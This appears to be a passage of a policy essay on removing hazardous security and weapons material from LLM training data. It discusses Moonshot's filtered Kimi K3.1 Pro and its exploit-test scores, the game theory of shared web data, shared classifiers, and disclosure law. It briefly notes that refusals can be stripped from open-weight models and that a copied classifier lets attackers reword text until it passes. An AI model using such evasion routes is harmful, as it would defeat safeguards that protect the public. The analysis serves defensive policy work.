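Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company said it did not want an open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

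Moonshot found that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company attributed this partly to security material in the general text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final adjustments. The company also attributed it partly to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept the general coding tasks.

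It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
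| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The version that kept the material improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and the released version, which lacked it, improved by 47.7, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the gain.

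These results can't show where the remaining skill came from. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. The removal did not affect what K3 had learned in pretraining, so K3.1 Pro is not a filtered model in the sense used here. Its later training could have made it better at using that older knowledge. General coding practice could also account for much of the skill, because someone who can find and repair a flaw already understands much of what an attacker needs. The removal may also have missed some security text, which people or models could have written.

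Moonshot did not vary the amount of model-written web text, so the comparison provides no evidence for or against reabsorption. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so it measured the ability to work out an attack more than the recall of published facts. Filtering may affect biological knowledge differently.

Another possible source is deliberate training on another company's model. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train K3. If that is true, K3 depended on another developer's release much more directly than it would through a web crawl. The article suggests that K3's weak cybersecurity results fit the accusation. One possible reason is that if a model refuses to write exploits, its outputs contain few for another model to learn from.

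DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also limits what Moonshot's restraint can achieve, because an attacker who wants an open-weight model can choose it over the released K3.1 Pro, which solved fewer of the tasks. The older K3 is also still available. In British and American government tests of an attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* quotes the agencies' conclusion that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directed it and gave it access to the network.

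Moonshot argues that open-weight models also help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Removing more of the model's security skills would have reduced that benefit too. A company loses much less ordinary usefulness by removing knowledge of how to make a nerve agent.

### Two developers and one web

Developers share the web as a source of training data. Each company pays the full cost of its own filter, but other companies get part of the benefit, because a filtered model adds a smaller amount of hazardous text to the web pages they later crawl.

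Suppose that there are two developers, A and B, and that a filter costs each of them 4 units in computation, staff time and lost performance. A developer's own filter is worth 3 units to it, since its model is less likely to cause a disaster. It is worth another 2 units to the other developer, whose next crawl is cleaner. The outcomes are:

| | B filters | B doesn't filter |
|---|---|---|
| A filters | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
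| A doesn't filter | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Neither gains or loses |

Whatever B does, A is better off by one unit if it doesn't filter, and the same is true of B. If each follows its own interest, neither filters, although both would gain if both did. This happens only when:

own benefit < cost < own benefit + benefit to the other developer

Suppose each developer that filters spends 4 units to do so. If a filter were worth 5 units to the developer that used it, both developers would filter without any agreement. If it were worth 3 units to that developer and only half a unit to the other, each would be half a unit worse off when both filtered than when neither did. The case for cooperating to limit reabsorption therefore depends on how much one developer's filter benefits the other through the web.

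OpenAI and Moonshot removed hazardous material without other developers promising to do the same, so the benefits to them apparently outweighed the downsides. One benefit may be the freedom to release weights, since UK AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify an open release. The downsides can also be small. Filtering did little harm to general performance in the experiments described earlier, and OpenAI needed less new effort because it had already built its filters for GPT-4o.

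Other developers also benefit only after a delay. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, but its training data ended in June 2024, so web text that another company's model wrote in those 14 months could not affect it. If a company starts filtering today, a competitor's model may not benefit for a year or more. Hazardous pages that earlier models wrote will still be online, and people will still have any unfiltered open-weight models they have already downloaded.

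One company's filter makes less difference when there are more developers. Suppose four companies' models each write a quarter of the model-written web, and three of the companies filter. The supply of accidental hazardous text, such as a stray detail in an article for a content site, could fall by up to three quarters. But people who wanted hazardous text would switch to the fourth company's model, so the supply of deliberately requested text might barely fall.

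The example leaves out the public, which benefits whenever fewer people can build weapons. This gives governments a reason to care about hazard filters whether or not models learn from each other's text.

Developers also depend on one another because they justify releases by comparing their models with those already available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* argues that gpt-oss adds little to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models. According to Maier, Moonshot points out that K3.1 Pro lags behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. Such comparisons are reasonable for estimating the extra harm from one release. But if every company uses them, each permissive release makes the next one easier to defend, and the accepted level of danger can rise in small steps.

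### How strong is the dependence?

The dependence looks weak on the figures used so far. In the earlier estimate, a filter with 90 percent recall missed 250,000 hazardous tokens from models and 750,000 from people. Suppose that a single company's models wrote 40 percent of the model-written tokens, and that a hazard filter would have reduced their hazardous output by 80 percent. The total in the other developer's corpus would then fall by:

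250,000 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 80,000 tokens, or 8 percent

The developer could do slightly better alone by raising its filter's recall from 90 to 91 percent, which would keep out another 100,000 tokens. In the most pessimistic case considered earlier, models accounted for 2.25 million of the 3 million missed tokens, and the other company's filter would keep out 720,000, or 24 percent of all those missed. To match that alone, the developer would have to cut its own miss rate by about a quarter.

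Other developers' releases matter least to a developer's filtering when people have already published the hazardous facts widely, because a few more copies add little to what a model learns. Effective refusals would also reduce the dependence by keeping hazardous answers off the web, even if most models had learned the facts. But some hazardous facts are not widely published, and refusals sometimes fail. The shared Grok conversations included forbidden instructions, and people can strip the refusals from open-weight models.

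One developer's filtering depends most on other developers' releases when a fact is missing from the human-written web, such as one a model learned from scanned manuals. Once model-written text containing that fact is online, every later crawl could include it. The most plausible examples are in cybersecurity, where AI agents now find new security flaws, though many of those facts soon go out of date. There is no comparable evidence for biology.

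Even then, other developers can respond with their own filters. An unfiltered model elsewhere makes their task harder in proportion to how much of its text gets past those filters, but filtering can still help.

### Shared filters and a screened crawl

Sharing hazard classifiers would help developers with the part of the problem they control. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for another model, and a small developer could similarly reuse a larger company's filters. Classifiers with better recall would also keep out more hazardous text written by people, which restrictions on other companies' models cannot do.

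The main obstacle to sharing filters is the need to keep them secret. An attacker could learn which techniques experts consider important from a list of terms built to catch actual weapons knowledge, though not from O'Brien and colleagues' list of proxy terms. Anyone with a copy of a classifier could reword a document until it passed. Companies could share their filters only with developers they trust, but that might leave out the companies least likely to build their own.

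If every developer used the same classifier, a page it missed would enter all of their corpora, and each resulting model might then repeat the page's contents in similar words. Developers could reduce this risk by adding their own checks to the shared classifier.

Shared lists of web addresses are simpler and could quickly block a site that had published something dangerous, but they would miss copies at other addresses. A list of the most dangerous pages on the web would also have to be kept as secret as a list of technical terms.

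Another option is to screen a public crawl, such as Common Crawl, once for everyone. This could filter the data used by many developers who would never build a hazard filter, with a more expensive classifier than any of them could afford. But it would have little effect on companies that run their own crawlers, and historians and security researchers would lose pages they had good reasons to study.

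If Common Crawl published the screened crawl alongside the original, anyone could compare the two and extract the missing pages as a ready-made collection of hazardous text. Labels on individual pages would have the same effect. To avoid this, Common Crawl would have to screen new crawls before release and never publish the full versions. Older crawls would remain a problem because many people already have copies.

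### Removal before publication

When a user tries to share a conversation publicly, the company that runs the chatbot could check it with a classifier and block the link if the conversation contains weapons instructions. The company would need to check only shared conversations, a small part of the total, and could use classifiers it already runs on users' messages. A wrongly blocked link would inconvenience one user, so the company could use a strict setting.

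Removing a page after publication works less well, because an archive or a crawler may already have copied it, as with the shared ChatGPT conversations. A takedown also draws attention to a dangerous page that few people may have noticed.

Neither method covers text that a user copies into a blog or writes with an open-weight model at home. Website hosts could screen some of that text, but they would have to examine everything their customers published, most of which has nothing to do with weapons.

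### Disclosure and the law

A developer that knew which models had learned from unfiltered data could better judge what to expect from web text. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning programmers, examines the summaries Google published for Gemini 3 and Gemma 4. The summaries place the amount of text in the highest bracket, above 10 trillion tokens, but don't name any datasets.

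The law's purpose partly explains this vagueness. According to the same post, the Act's preamble says the summaries should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest to exercise their rights, and should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed. Such a summary could mention filtering without indicating how well the filter worked. Voluntary disclosure also has gaps. In the *Google Transparency Report* by CRFM, a Stanford University research centre, Google scored zero on disclosing how it acquires its training data.

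AsiaOne reports that China's draft export controls from October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. These rules would govern exports rather than training data, but they could still influence training if regulators treated releasing open weights as an export. A company might then remove cyber material from its training data so that it could publish its model.

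The most useful disclosure about reabsorption would be a test with and without the filter, like Moonshot's, and Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. The test would be more informative if the developer applied the filter from the start of pretraining and reported recall separately for human-written and model-written pages. Other companies could use those figures to judge whether model-written pages need special treatment, and the developer could publish them without revealing its word list or the pages it removed.
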